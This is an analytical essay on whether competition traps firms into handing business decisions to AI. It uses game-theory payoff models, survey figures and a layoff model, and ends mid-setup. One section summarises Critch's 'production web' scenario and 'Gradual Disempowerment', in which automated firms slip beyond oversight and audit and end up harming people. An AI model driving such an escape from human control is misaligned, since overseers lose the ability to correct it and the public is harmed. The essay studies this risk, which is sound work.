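# Competitive automation of corporate decisions: are firms trapped in a Red Queen race they would rather leave?

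## Which business decisions firms hand to AI, and what a Red Queen race is

Firms have used software to make some decisions for decades. Airlines reprice seats by algorithm, and banks' computers refuse card payments that look fraudulent. Since about 2023, large language models and the AI agents built on them (programs that carry out multi-step tasks and operate other software) have extended this to decisions that used to need a manager. Many writers argue that competition gives firms little choice, because a firm that keeps people deciding is slower and more expensive than a rival that does not, and it loses customers until it automates too. Once every firm has followed, none is ahead and all have less control over their business than before.

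That argument claims both that rivals push firms towards AI and that the firms would rather not adopt it. People often treat these as one claim, but a firm may well feel pushed towards something it would have done anyway. Both claims are easier to judge once it is clear what firms are handing over, how completely, and what sort of race they are supposed to be in.

### Three kinds of decision, four degrees of handing over

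Management decisions commit the firm's money or people, as when a manufacturer chooses which supplier gets a two-year contract. Pricing decisions set what the customer pays, as when a hotel raises tonight's room rate because the place across the street has filled up. Operating decisions keep the daily work moving, and a warehouse makes dozens of them a day, such as ordering more packing tape when stock runs low. These categories overlap, since a large enough reorder is a management decision, but they differ in how often decisions come up and how hard they are to undo. A person can read every supplier contract before the firm signs it, but not every price change in an online shop that makes thousands. However, a bad price may last only an hour, while a bad contract lasts two years.

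Take the hotel again. It can hand its room rates to AI in four degrees:

1. AI advises. The software suggests €140 for tonight, and the revenue manager weighs that against whatever else she knows and sets the rate herself.
2. AI decides after approval. The software prepares the change to €140 but cannot put it through until she accepts it.
3. AI decides and people review later. The rate changes at once. On Monday she goes through last week's rates and corrects the settings if she dislikes what she sees.
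4. AI decides without routine review. The rate changes, and nobody looks unless a guest complains or revenue drops.

Delegation means letting an AI system make a business decision without a person approving it first, even if someone reviews it later. A hotel that only takes pricing advice from software, or that must approve each price before it takes effect, has not delegated its pricing, however much it relies on the software.

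Regulators have begun to draw similar scales. The *Mills Review*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, forecasts a shift from services led by people to services that customers and firms delegate to AI. Its "spectrum of autonomy", as the law firm A&O Shearman summarises it, runs from people performing and directing individual tasks to people setting boundaries, granting permissions and monitoring outcomes.

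Human oversight is the ability of people at the firm to understand, correct and stop AI decisions. It usually shrinks as a firm moves down the list, but not always. A revenue manager who accepts three hundred suggested rates a day without reading them provides very little oversight, even though the AI's rates need approval. A hotel that reviews rates later, keeps good records and can switch the software off in a minute may have more oversight.

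Shareholders have also long handed decisions to chief executives whose aims may differ from their own. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a November 2026 speech on this point by Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Hall said that AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but that neither delegation nor the risk that agent and principal want different things is new. He asked for governance, transparency and accountability and did not call for new rules. However, the usual means of keeping a manager in line, such as bonuses and the threat of dismissal, may not carry over to software in any obvious way.

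### Lost jobs and lost oversight

Public argument about AI in companies is mostly about jobs, but job losses and the loss of human oversight can happen separately. A publisher that dismisses nine of its ten translators and has the tenth check and approve every machine translation has cut jobs but kept a person in charge of what it prints. A bank that lets a model approve loans, moves its loan officers to sales and never checks the model's decisions has lost oversight without cutting jobs.

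The evidence so far mostly shows firms adopting AI without large job losses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, and nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years.

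Goldman Sachs found much the same when it surveyed alumni of its training programme for American small businesses in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 84% of the owners who used AI had not changed their workforce because of it, while 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. The share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42%, and about 74% had no formal policy on how employees may use it. The survey covered graduates of only one programme, so these percentages are weak evidence about small firms in general. Still, AI use in this group moved closer to the owners' own decisions, while most owners reported no change in their workforce because of it.

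Neither survey covered who makes the final decision. British financial regulators came closer by asking firms whether they understand the AI systems they run. In the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 46% of firms reported only a "partial understanding" of their AI, largely because outside suppliers had built so many of the models, while 34% reported a complete understanding. A bank that only partly understands its AI may keep all its staff and have a person sign each decision, yet still lack much of what oversight requires.

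### The Red Queen, from Carroll to competing firms

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), the Red Queen drags Alice along at a run until she is out of breath, but they are still under the tree where they started. When Alice says that running in her own country would generally get her somewhere else, the Queen answers that here "it takes all the running you can do, to keep in the same place", and that to get anywhere Alice would have to run twice as fast.

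The evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen took up the scene in his 1973 paper *A New Evolutionary Law*. Using fossil data on how long species, genera and families survive, he plotted how many lineages in each of many groups of organisms were still alive at each age. On a logarithmic scale the points fell roughly on straight lines, so within a group the chance of dying out stayed about the same however long a lineage had already lasted. But if natural selection keeps improving the fit between a species and its surroundings, old lineages should be safer than young ones.

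Van Valen's explanation was that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which also evolve. When foxes get faster, life gets worse for rabbits that have not changed. Each gain for one species is a loss to others, so all must keep adapting, and none becomes safer as a result. Palaeontologists have since disputed how constant extinction rates are, but the explanation spread well beyond their field.

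William Barnett and Morten Hansen applied the Red Queen idea to companies in *The Red Queen in Organizational Evolution* (1996). In their version, firms learn by competing. A firm under pressure from a competitor looks for ways to do better. If it finds one, it becomes a stronger competitor, which sets its rivals searching, and their improvements put the first firm under pressure again. Barnett and Hansen tested the idea on the survival of banks in Illinois. They allowed that the process can also harm a firm, because lessons from old contests may be wrong for new conditions. A Red Queen race, then, is a contest in which each firm must keep improving just to hold its place, because its rivals improve too.

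Firms differ in two ways from the rabbits in evolutionary accounts of the Red Queen race. They can prefer to stop running, and they can sometimes arrange to stop, through an industry standard or by asking for a law. It therefore makes sense to ask whether firms in such a race would like it to end. The definition leaves that open. Supermarkets that all installed barcode scanners may have ended up with much the same market shares as before, but that doesn't mean any of them wanted to go back to typing in prices by hand.

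Firms can be in a Red Queen race without handing decisions to AI. Two hotel chains, for example, can compete hard over whose software forecasts demand better while a person sets every rate at both. Rivalry pushes a firm from having a person approve each decision to having one review it later only where waiting for approval puts the firm at a disadvantage to rivals that no longer wait. This is plausible for an online shop's prices, but much less so for a two-year supply contract, where a day's delay hardly matters.

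### How far firms had gone by late 2026

The broadest official count comes from the US Census Bureau, which asks a large rotating sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did so from December 2025 to early May 2026. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the survey results, lists 21.8% for the survey up to 26 July, 24.6% up to 4 October and 25.0% up to 1 November.

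The Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services". Since then it has asked about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the older, lower figures are not comparable with the newer ones. An executive order then led the Bureau to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI", starting with the collection that began on 19 October 2026. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the new wording, which includes forecasting and pricing among its examples. Two surveys with that wording are too few to tell whether it affects firms' answers.

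Counting firms also understates how much of the economy is involved, because larger firms are more likely to use AI. In Willison's averages of the six surveys up to 4 October, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by employment.

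All of this measures use. A firm where one clerk drafts letters with a chatbot counts exactly as much as a firm whose prices change all night with nobody watching. The newest official survey that goes further is the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which appeared on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents, and 80% of those had deployed some. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) gives the breakdown, in which one firm can appear several times:

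| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Nearest degree of handing over |
|---|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% | AI advises |
| Act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% | AI decides after approval, for those actions |
| Act within predefined rules | 46% | Later review or no routine review, inside the rules |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% | Later review or no routine review |

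News accounts highlighted the 2% figure, which probably understates delegation. An agent that acts within rules also acts without asking anyone, so it meets the definition above, though how much it decides depends on the rules. "Reorder when stock falls below fifty" leaves it almost nothing to decide, while "charge anything between €90 and €200" lets it set the price. The survey's categories do not separate these cases, so the share of firms that had delegated substantial decisions could be anywhere from 2% to around half.

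Few of the surveyed firms used AI agents for high-stakes actions. No more than 9% used them to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, or planned to within a year. For automated messages to customers, 16% used them, or 34% including planned deployments. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news item that draws on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, and that only 24% of the surveyed firms claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy from outside suppliers.

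The sample is small and, as Legal 500 points out, describes the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The law firm Lewis Silkin also notes in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) that ten respondents ran 62% of all the systems that firms rated highly material. A handful of large banks could therefore change the real extent of delegation without moving the percentages much. The 2024 survey also reported a figure of 2%, but the two can't be compared to find a trend, because the 2026 figure is the share of firms and covers only agents, while the 2024 figure was the share of all AI applications whose decisions were fully autonomous. In 2024, 55% of applications involved some automated decision-making.

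Outside British finance the reported figures are much higher but much less reliable. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) covers 1,754 business and government leaders, of whom 41% said their organisations let AI agents make or approve material business decisions and 19% said they let agents sign and execute contracts. EY sells advice on controlling AI, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as "material". The figures on oversight may be more informative, since executives have little reason to make themselves look careless. Only 65% said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access, and 52% said they monitored most or all of their agents live.

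In late 2026, rival banks were using agents nearly everywhere, but nearly all kept a person deciding on trades and payments. This looks like mutual restraint, the outcome in which every firm keeps people deciding, but the percentages don't show why the banks hold back. Each bank may be content to do so as long as the others do. Or each may be waiting only until the agents are good enough and the regulator relaxed enough, and will then delegate whatever the others do, gladly or reluctantly. Economists have separate names for these situations, from the prisoner's dilemma to the assurance game, and they call for quite different responses. Telling them apart requires asking firms whether they would keep people in charge if their rivals did, and none of these surveys included that question.

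## How to tell a true dilemma from other games

Whether rival firms are trapped in a race they would rather leave depends on how they rank three outcomes: every firm keeps people making the decisions, every firm automates them, or only some do. The best-known ranking is that of the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Police hold two suspects in separate cells, and each can confess or stay silent. Whatever the other does, a suspect gets a shorter sentence by confessing, so both confess, and both spend longer in prison than if both had stayed silent.

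*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a blog post about states and laboratories competing to build superintelligence, argues that the race can be a prisoner's dilemma or one of several other games, depending on the payoffs, meaning what each side gets from each outcome. Writers on AI often take the prisoner's dilemma for granted. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models individuals who rely on AI and finds a prisoner's dilemma where they lack shared norms and do not communicate. The game that firms face when they decide whether to delegate also depends on their payoffs, and a small model shows what to look for.

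### Two hotels and four letters

Picture two hotels on opposite sides of a street. Each earns a profit of 10 (in units of €100,000 a year, say) while a revenue manager approves its room rates. Each must decide whether to delegate its pricing to AI, without knowing what the other will do. The model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Four letters stand for what delegation changes:

- Own gain (g) is what a firm saves by delegating, less the value to it of the oversight it gives up. If automatic pricing saves a hotel 1, but its manager used to prevent mistakes that would have cost it 2, then g is −1.
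- Share shift (m) is profit that moves from a firm that keeps people deciding to a rival that delegates. When a tour group cancels at ten in the evening, software can cut the rate at once, while the hotel across the street waits for its manager to come in. Some of that hotel's guests book with the faster one.
- Spillover (e) is harm that one firm's delegation does to a rival beyond the share shift. Rates that jump about all night may teach travellers to hold out for last-minute bargains at both hotels. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model a different example, the spending that rivals lose when a firm's laid-off workers have less money.
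- The penalty for delegating alone (b) is an extra cost, such as blame or liability, that falls on a firm only while its rivals have not delegated. A newspaper will make more of software that charged stranded travellers €600 if the hotel opposite still has a person setting its rates.

These give the profit of either hotel in each of the four situations it can be in:

| This hotel | Its rival | Profit | g=−1, m=3, e=1, b=0 | g=−1, m=3, e=1, b=4 | g=2, m=3, e=1, b=0 |
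|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps people deciding | Keeps people deciding | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delegates | Keeps people deciding | 10 + g + m − b | 12 | 8 | 15 |
| Keeps people deciding | Delegates | 10 − m − e | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Delegates | Delegates | 10 + g − e | 8 | 8 | 11 |

The first set of numbers is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival keeps its manager in charge, a hotel earns 10 by doing the same and 12 by delegating. If the rival delegates, the hotel earns 6 by keeping its manager in charge and 8 by delegating too. Delegating is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the rival does. Both hotels delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept their managers in charge. An agreement to do so would not hold unless someone enforced it, because each hotel could earn 12 by breaking it while the other kept to it.

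The second set differs only in the penalty for delegating alone, which is now 4. A hotel that delegates while its rival holds back earns 8 instead of 12, so it does better to hold back too. But if the rival has delegated, following still beats holding out, by 8 to 6. Because each firm does best to match its rival, this is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt after a story that goes back to Rousseau. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so waiting for the stag is worthwhile only if the other hunter can be trusted to wait too.

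The hotels' assurance game has two Nash equilibria, sets of choices from which no firm gains by changing its own choice alone. In one, both hotels hold back and get 10 each, and in the other, both delegate and get 8 each. Neither hotel would want to break an agreement to hold back, so no one has to enforce it. With these payoffs, each hotel only needs to think the other is more likely than not to hold back.

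In the third set, the software saves the hotel more than the lost oversight is worth, so g is 2. Delegating is dominant again, so both hotels automate, just as they did in the prisoner's dilemma. Each has reason to fear being left behind, since holding out alone would bring in 6 instead of 11. Despite this pressure, they are not in a dilemma, because both end up with 11, which is more than they started with. A law that put their managers back in charge would cost each of them 1.

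### What decides which game it is

Two calculations distinguish a true dilemma from other games. The first is how delegating changes a firm's profit. If its rival keeps people deciding, delegating adds g + m − b. If the rival has delegated, delegating changes the firm's profit from 10 − m − e to 10 + g − e, a difference of g + m. The spillover e cancels out because the rival imposes it whatever the firm does.

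The other calculation is whether firms are sorry afterwards. They earn 10 under mutual restraint and 10 + g − e once both have delegated, so they are worse off whenever g is smaller than e. Put together, and leaving aside ties:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, g + m is greater than both zero and b, and g is less than e.
- In an assurance game, g + m is greater than zero but less than b.
- In a game with no dilemma, g + m is greater than both zero and b, and g is greater than e.

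If g + m is below zero and a firm that delegates alone is penalized or gains nothing, firms keep people in charge whatever their rivals do. This may be the usual case for two-year supply contracts.

The usual definition of a stag hunt, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), adds that both players prefer the cooperative outcome, which here requires g to be less than e. Without that condition, the penalty for going first can prevent a change that all the firms want. With g = 2, m = 3, e = 1 and b = 6, a hotel earns 10 when both hold back, 9 by delegating alone and 11 when both delegate, so each waits for the other to go first. Two industries may therefore look equally cautious from outside, although firms in one prefer that everyone hold back and firms in the other would prefer that everyone delegate.

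Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, described the prisoner's dilemma by comparing how a person's choice affects that person with how it affects the other. When b is zero, a hotel that keeps its manager in charge gives up g + m and leaves its rival better off by m + e, whatever the rival does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, each hotel's restraint costs it 2 and is worth 4 to the other, so both would gain by exchanging restraint if they could trust each other. In the game with no dilemma, restraint costs 5 and is worth 4, so they would not gain from the exchange. Because m is on both sides of the comparison, only g and e affect the result.

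### What could make firms wait for each other

Without b, delegating is either worthwhile whether or not rivals do it or not worthwhile in either case, because it adds g + m both ways. So if firms would keep people in charge as long as their rivals did, but not otherwise, something must make delegating more attractive once rivals have done it. At least three things could do this.

Shared blame can also lead firms to make the same choice. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who worry about their reputations can have good reason to copy other managers' investments, even when their own information points the other way, because a mistake damages a career less when others have made it too. A finance director whose bank is the only one letting software approve loans carries the whole risk of a scandal, but if every bank does it, the same scandal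 looks like the industry's mistake.

Another case is trade between automated firms. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that what a buyer will pay for an AI agent depends on the agents that other buyers have. A hotel's agent can sell fifty rooms to a tour operator at midnight only if the operator has an agent that can answer, and operators may not install one until several hotels have. A hotel that delegates earlier gets only part of the saving, and b is the part it misses.

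Finally, customers or investors may punish laggards more harshly than they reward leaders. Suppose the last hotel with slow pricing still loses 3, but the first with fast pricing nets only 0.5 because it spends the rest of its gain persuading guests to trust the system. Then b is 2.5, and with g at −1, delegating alone yields 9.5, slightly less than holding back.

Alternatively, the first firm to delegate may gain an advantage, such as free publicity, that vanishes when a rival follows, so delegating is worthwhile only while the rival holds back. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest between two drivers heading straight at each other. In its stable outcomes, one firm delegates and the other keeps people in charge.

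Real rivals are rarely as alike as the two hotels. If one belongs to a large chain that faces no penalty for delegating alone, and the other to an independent owner who would face a penalty of 4, the chain will delegate whatever the independent does. The independent would hold back if the chain did, but it knows the chain won't, so it delegates too, and both earn 8 instead of 10. The encyclopedia entry classes such games as a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player's choice depends on knowing the other's preferences. One firm like the chain could therefore be enough to lead a whole industry to delegate, even if all the other firms would gladly keep people in charge together.

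When there are many firms, the number that hold back also matters. Schelling asked how many would have to hold back together to do better than if nobody did, even if the rest did not join them. In a town with twenty hotels, three that keep their managers in charge may lose guests to the other seventeen, whereas eighteen might come out ahead. The two that automated would do better still, which is why such groups are hard to hold together.

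### Why share shift drops out

When both hotels delegate, m no longer affects their profits, because neither is slower than the other and guests have no reason to switch. Doubling m to 6 in the prisoner's dilemma raises the profit from delegating alone from 12 to 15 and cuts the profit from holding out alone from 6 to 3, but each hotel still earns 8 when both delegate. This is the simplest form of the Red Queen race. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also find that gains in market share cancel out, which they call a Red Queen effect.

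Better AI may well increase m, because it widens the gap in speed or cost between a firm that uses it and one that does not. A larger m puts more pressure on a firm to follow its rivals, but it doesn't affect whether the firms end up better or worse off. The third set of numbers, where each firm ends up with 11, is as much a Red Queen race as the first, where each ends up with 8. Evidence that firms feel they have to keep up therefore bears on m, not on the claim that they are trapped, which is about g and e.

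### What a board's complaint proves

Boards that complain about the race usually say they wish their rivals would slow down. The wish is probably sincere, but it isn't evidence of a trap, because any firm would like its competitors to be slower. In all three games, a hotel that keeps its manager in charge earns 10 if its rival does the same and 6 if its rival delegates. The loss of 4 is m + e, which doesn't depend on g or b, the two numbers that differ between the games.

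The games differ in what this firm would do if its rivals held back. In the assurance game it would hold back too, because a payoff of 10 is more than 8. In the prisoner's dilemma and the game with no dilemma, it would delegate alone, for a payoff of 12 or 15. These two games differ in whether the firm would accept a rule that binds it as well as its rivals.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | No dilemma |
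|---|---|---|---|
| Wishes its rival would hold back | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would hold back if its rival did | No | Yes | No |
| Would accept a rule that binds both | Yes | Yes | No |

Ice hockey illustrates how informative the last row can be. Players skated without helmets when the choice was theirs, but in secret ballots they almost always favoured a rule requiring helmets, according to a Taipei Times (2005) article on Schelling's work. Because the rule would bind the voter too, a vote for it shows more than a wish to restrict opponents.

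A vote like that rules out the game with no dilemma, but it doesn't show which of the other two games the players were in. In the *Newsweek* report that Schelling quoted, one player said he wore no helmet "because the other guys don't", which sounds like an assurance game. Others believed that helmets would put them at a disadvantage, which would give them a reason to skate bareheaded even if everyone else wore one.

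Schelling's article also gives a reason to doubt that a questionnaire could settle the matter. After a teammate's head injury, the Boston hockey player Don Awrey declared that he would start wearing a helmet and did not care what anybody said, but Schelling reported that he still played without one. An executive who says in a survey that her firm would keep people in charge if others did has even less at stake than Awrey had.

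A better test is to change what firms believe about their rivals and see whether their plans change. In the model, only b makes a firm's best choice depend on its rival's. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran such an experiment in a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. They asked firms how widely they thought competitors had adopted AI and robotics, then gave a random half the accurate figures. Most firms had guessed too low. Those given the figures planned to adopt more robotics, but there was no significant effect on plans for AI.

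A follow-up in several European countries did find that information about others' adoption can raise investment in AI. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary, firms that had overestimated others' adoption generally left their own forecasts unchanged. In an assurance game, learning that rivals were adopting less than expected should have made at least some of these firms less eager to adopt.

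This is only weak evidence against the assurance game, because the experiments measured adoption rather than delegation, and the information may also have changed firms' views of the technology itself. A manager who hears that half her competitors use robots may conclude that robots work, which raises her estimate of g but not of b. Menkhoff ran a similar experiment with German firms, and those not yet using AI became more optimistic about their business when they learned how many competitors used it, which suggests they didn't take the news mainly as a threat.

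### Losses that fall on the public

The losses described so far all fall on the firms. The firm that delegates loses the value of human oversight, which is part of g. A rival that keeps people deciding loses the share shift, which the delegating firm gains. The spillover harms the rival whatever it does. A fourth kind of loss falls on people outside these firms, such as travellers who pay triple during a storm, or applicants whom every bank in a city turns down because the banks' models share a flaw.

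A loss of this kind does not change the firms' game. Suppose that each hotel that delegates causes the public a loss of 3. In the game with no dilemma, the hotels still earn 10, 15, 6 and 11 in the four situations, and both are still happy to delegate. Together they gain 2 and the public loses 6. So a government can have good reason to step in even where no firm is trapped, and it cannot judge the public's loss from a board's statement that it is happy with delegation.

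Conversely, when firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, the money they lose may go to their customers. In Menkhoff's experiment, firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it. Such cuts hurt rivals and so add to the spillover, but customers pay less. Two hotels that want to return to slower pricing may want the higher room rates that came with it. Schelling noted in a footnote that a group that needs help organising its restraint may consist of "conspirators organizing a monopoly", and that its problem is not necessarily ours.

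The public's loss affects the firms' payoffs only if someone makes them pay for it, and a small charge may make firms want a rule against delegating without stopping them from doing it. If a liability rule cost each delegating hotel 2 in the game with no dilemma, g would fall from 2 to 0 and the payoffs would become 10, 13, 6 and 9. Both hotels would still delegate, but they would now be in a prisoner's dilemma and would welcome a rule that stopped them both. The charge would have to exceed 5, the original g + m, before a hotel kept its manager in charge whatever the other did.

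## The view that firms delegate whatever their rivals do

Many writers who call the automation of business a race believe that firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm will hand decisions to AI whether or not its rivals do, and all of them will regret it. Their reasons explain why a firm would delegate. Showing that firms would regret it is harder, because that depends on what AI costs and what exactly the firms lose.

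### The production web

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, told this as a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with "management assistant" software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their jobs, even settling some conflicts between staff. Companies that don't heavily automate their decisions start to fall behind, so they automate too.

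The automated companies close deals faster than companies run by people, and they trade more and more with each other. Firms in materials, construction, property and utilities, along with factories that can build almost anything, grow into a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers have received generous retirement packages. The firms stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the paper trail they would need for an audit. People get plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to build a strong legal case against the firms. Even the boards can't tell whether their companies still serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies no longer serve people, they are too well defended and too necessary to stop, and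 they use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need to live.

Critch then changes the details, but the ending stays the same. In one version engineers lose their work before managers do. In another the banks automate too, governments demand regular reports, and some countries attract the firms with looser rules until stricter countries give way or decline. He calls competitive pressure a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If someone wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. If business competition works like this, persuading one company to hold back achieves little. Critch therefore wants to reduce the pressure itself, as well as make each AI system care about human survival.

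The story is a thought experiment, and its crucial assumption is that companies that keep people making the decisions fall behind by enough to matter. Whether firms are trapped also depends less on how the story ends than on the earlier moment when a board gives up control of its own company.

### Why a board would stop checking

When readers pressed him in the comments, Critch described how a board might give up oversight of an automated chief executive. At first the two meet regularly, and the board's corrections keep the software's decisions close to what the board wants. Then the board comes to see these check-ins as slow and bureaucratic, and as the reason the company is losing ground, so it tells the chief executive to act without them. The software may warn that its decisions will suit the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would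 stop, but they never reach an agreement, partly, Critch says, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on.

On this view, the board loses oversight because of its own instructions, which the software follows. Paul Christiano, citing Carl Shulman, had objected that preserving human values should reduce efficiency very little. Critch answered that the loss may be tiny in the long run but not early on, when companies that ignore those values could quickly outcompete the rest. He concluded that one more researcher would do more good working out how companies and countries could agree on restraint than working on how to make AI follow instructions.

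In the terms of the two hotels, the board gives up oversight that is worth more than its check-ins cost, so the own gain g is negative. It does this to avoid losing business to faster rivals, which is the share shift m. Suppose the check-ins cost a firm 1 a year and prevent mistakes that would cost it 3, so g is −2. If a firm that keeps its check-ins loses 5 to a rival that has dropped them, dropping them adds 3 whatever the rival does, and both firms end up 2 poorer than they began. This is a prisoner's dilemma even without any spillover. But if slow firms lose only 1 to fast ones, both boards keep their check-ins. Critch's account doesn't establish how large the shift is.

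Critch's story also does not show that the boards could not restrain themselves, since their wish that rivals would stop fits an assurance game as well. If a board that dropped its check-ins alone would face enough blame, an agreement to keep them would hold without anyone to enforce it. The boards in the story never make an agreement, so we cannot tell whether one would hold.

The mechanism also fits only some decisions. A monthly board meeting could well delay a takeover bid or an urgent purchase of scarce components after a factory fire, but it doesn't delay changes to a hotel's room rates, which don't need the board's approval.

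### Reasons to delegate that have little to do with rivals

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden AI takeover. Their list of pressures is broader, with four reasons why firms will turn to AI.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives four reasons to expect firms to delegate decisions to AI. The first is competitive pressure. The paper predicts that AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, which would probably put firms that maintain strict human oversight at a significant disadvantage. Second, it expects AI to scale more easily than people do, because a firm can copy a trained system but has to train each new expert for years. Third, governments regulate and tax human labour heavily and AI hardly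 at all. Fourth, once people believe that AI will take over a task, firms and workers stop investing in the skills for it, which makes automation more likely.

Only the first of these depends on having rivals. A monopoly would also like staff that it can copy overnight and employ without paying social security contributions. These advantages increase g, and a large enough g makes delegating dominant but also makes firms glad to delegate. Evidence for cheap copying or light regulation therefore supports the claim that firms delegate whatever their rivals do, but weakens the claim that they are trapped. The damage that most concerns Kulveit and colleagues falls on humanity in general, and firms may cause it without being trapped themselves.

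Falling investment in skills, by contrast, could harm other firms. If every insurer stops training junior underwriters because it expects software to replace them, an insurer that later wants to return to human underwriters will find few to hire, whatever it did itself.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) likewise treat the erosion of control as a separate danger from AI agents that get loose and AI systems that rapidly improve themselves. They doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can stop the race, but the race they have in mind is mainly between governments seeking military and economic dominance. A government that fears conquest has far more to lose by stopping than a hotel chain does, so their argument doesn't carry over to ordinary firms.

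### A model in which firms lay off their own customers

None of these writers calculates what firms would lose, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do in the model of layoffs mentioned earlier. N firms compete in a sector. Each has L tasks, and a worker does each task for a wage w. AI can do a task at a lower cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c by automating it. The laid-off worker replaces a share η of the wage with new income. Workers spend a share λ of their income in the sector, so each automated task costs the sector ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales. The N firms split the sector's revenue equally, so the firm that laid the worker off loses only ℓ/N.

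Each firm chooses what share a of its tasks to automate. It also faces friction, k, the cost of fitting AI into the work, which rises with each further task. If P is the profit when nobody automates, a firm earns:

profit = P + L × [a(s − ℓ/N) − ka²/2 − (ℓ/N) × (the sum of the other firms' a)]

The last term is the harm that rivals do. It lowers the firm's profit, but the firm's own a is not in it, so the best choice of a is the same whatever the rivals choose. That is why automating is a dominant strategy in this model. A firm keeps going until the next task would cost as much to integrate as the firm gains from it, which happens at

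a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

or at full automation if that comes first. If the firms could choose one rate for everyone, they would count all the lost sales and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k. It is zero for a monopoly, which bears the whole loss itself, and it grows with the number of firms. No firm automates at all unless N is greater than N* = ℓ/s, because with few firms each one bears too much of the damage.

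Suppose seven retail chains employ 200 people each at €50,000 a year, and AI can do a job for €15,000. A firm saves €35,000 a year on each job it automates, before integration costs. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the wage and loses the other €35,000, half of which would have been spent at the seven chains. The chains therefore lose €17,500 in sales, or €2,500 each. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the same proportions as an illustration (c/w = 0.30, λ = 0.5, η = 0.30). Suppose also that integration costs a firm €250 for the first job, €500 for the second and so on.

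A chain acting alone gains €32,500 on each job before integration costs, so it stops automating after 130 jobs. If all seven chains decided together, they would count the full €17,500 of lost sales per job, and each would stop after 70.

| Jobs that each chain automates | Wages saved, less AI costs | Lost sales | Integration cost | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0 | €0 | €0 | €0 |
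| 70 (best common choice) | €2.45m | €1.23m | €0.61m | +€0.61m |
| 130 (what the chains choose) | €4.55m | €2.28m | €2.11m | +€0.16m |

An agreement to stop at 70 would not last by itself, because a chain that broke it and went on to 130 would gain €450,000. The other six would together lose €900,000.

### Where cheap AI ends the dilemma

The table also shows that the chains do better with 130 jobs automated than with none, even though they automate too much and lose most of the possible gain. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that workers and owners both lose, they are comparing the outcome with the best common rate. Firms can be worse off by that standard and still prefer the race to a situation where every firm keeps people in all the jobs.

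Without friction, the choice is all or nothing, and the model becomes the kind of game that the hotels played. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that it is a prisoner's dilemma when N is above N* and s is below ℓ, so that automating a job costs the sector more in sales than it saves in wages. With their own illustrative values that isn't so, since s is 0.70w and ℓ is only 0.35w. AI would have to cost more than 65% of the wage. Here are the seven chains without friction, with AI at 80% of the wage and then at 30%:

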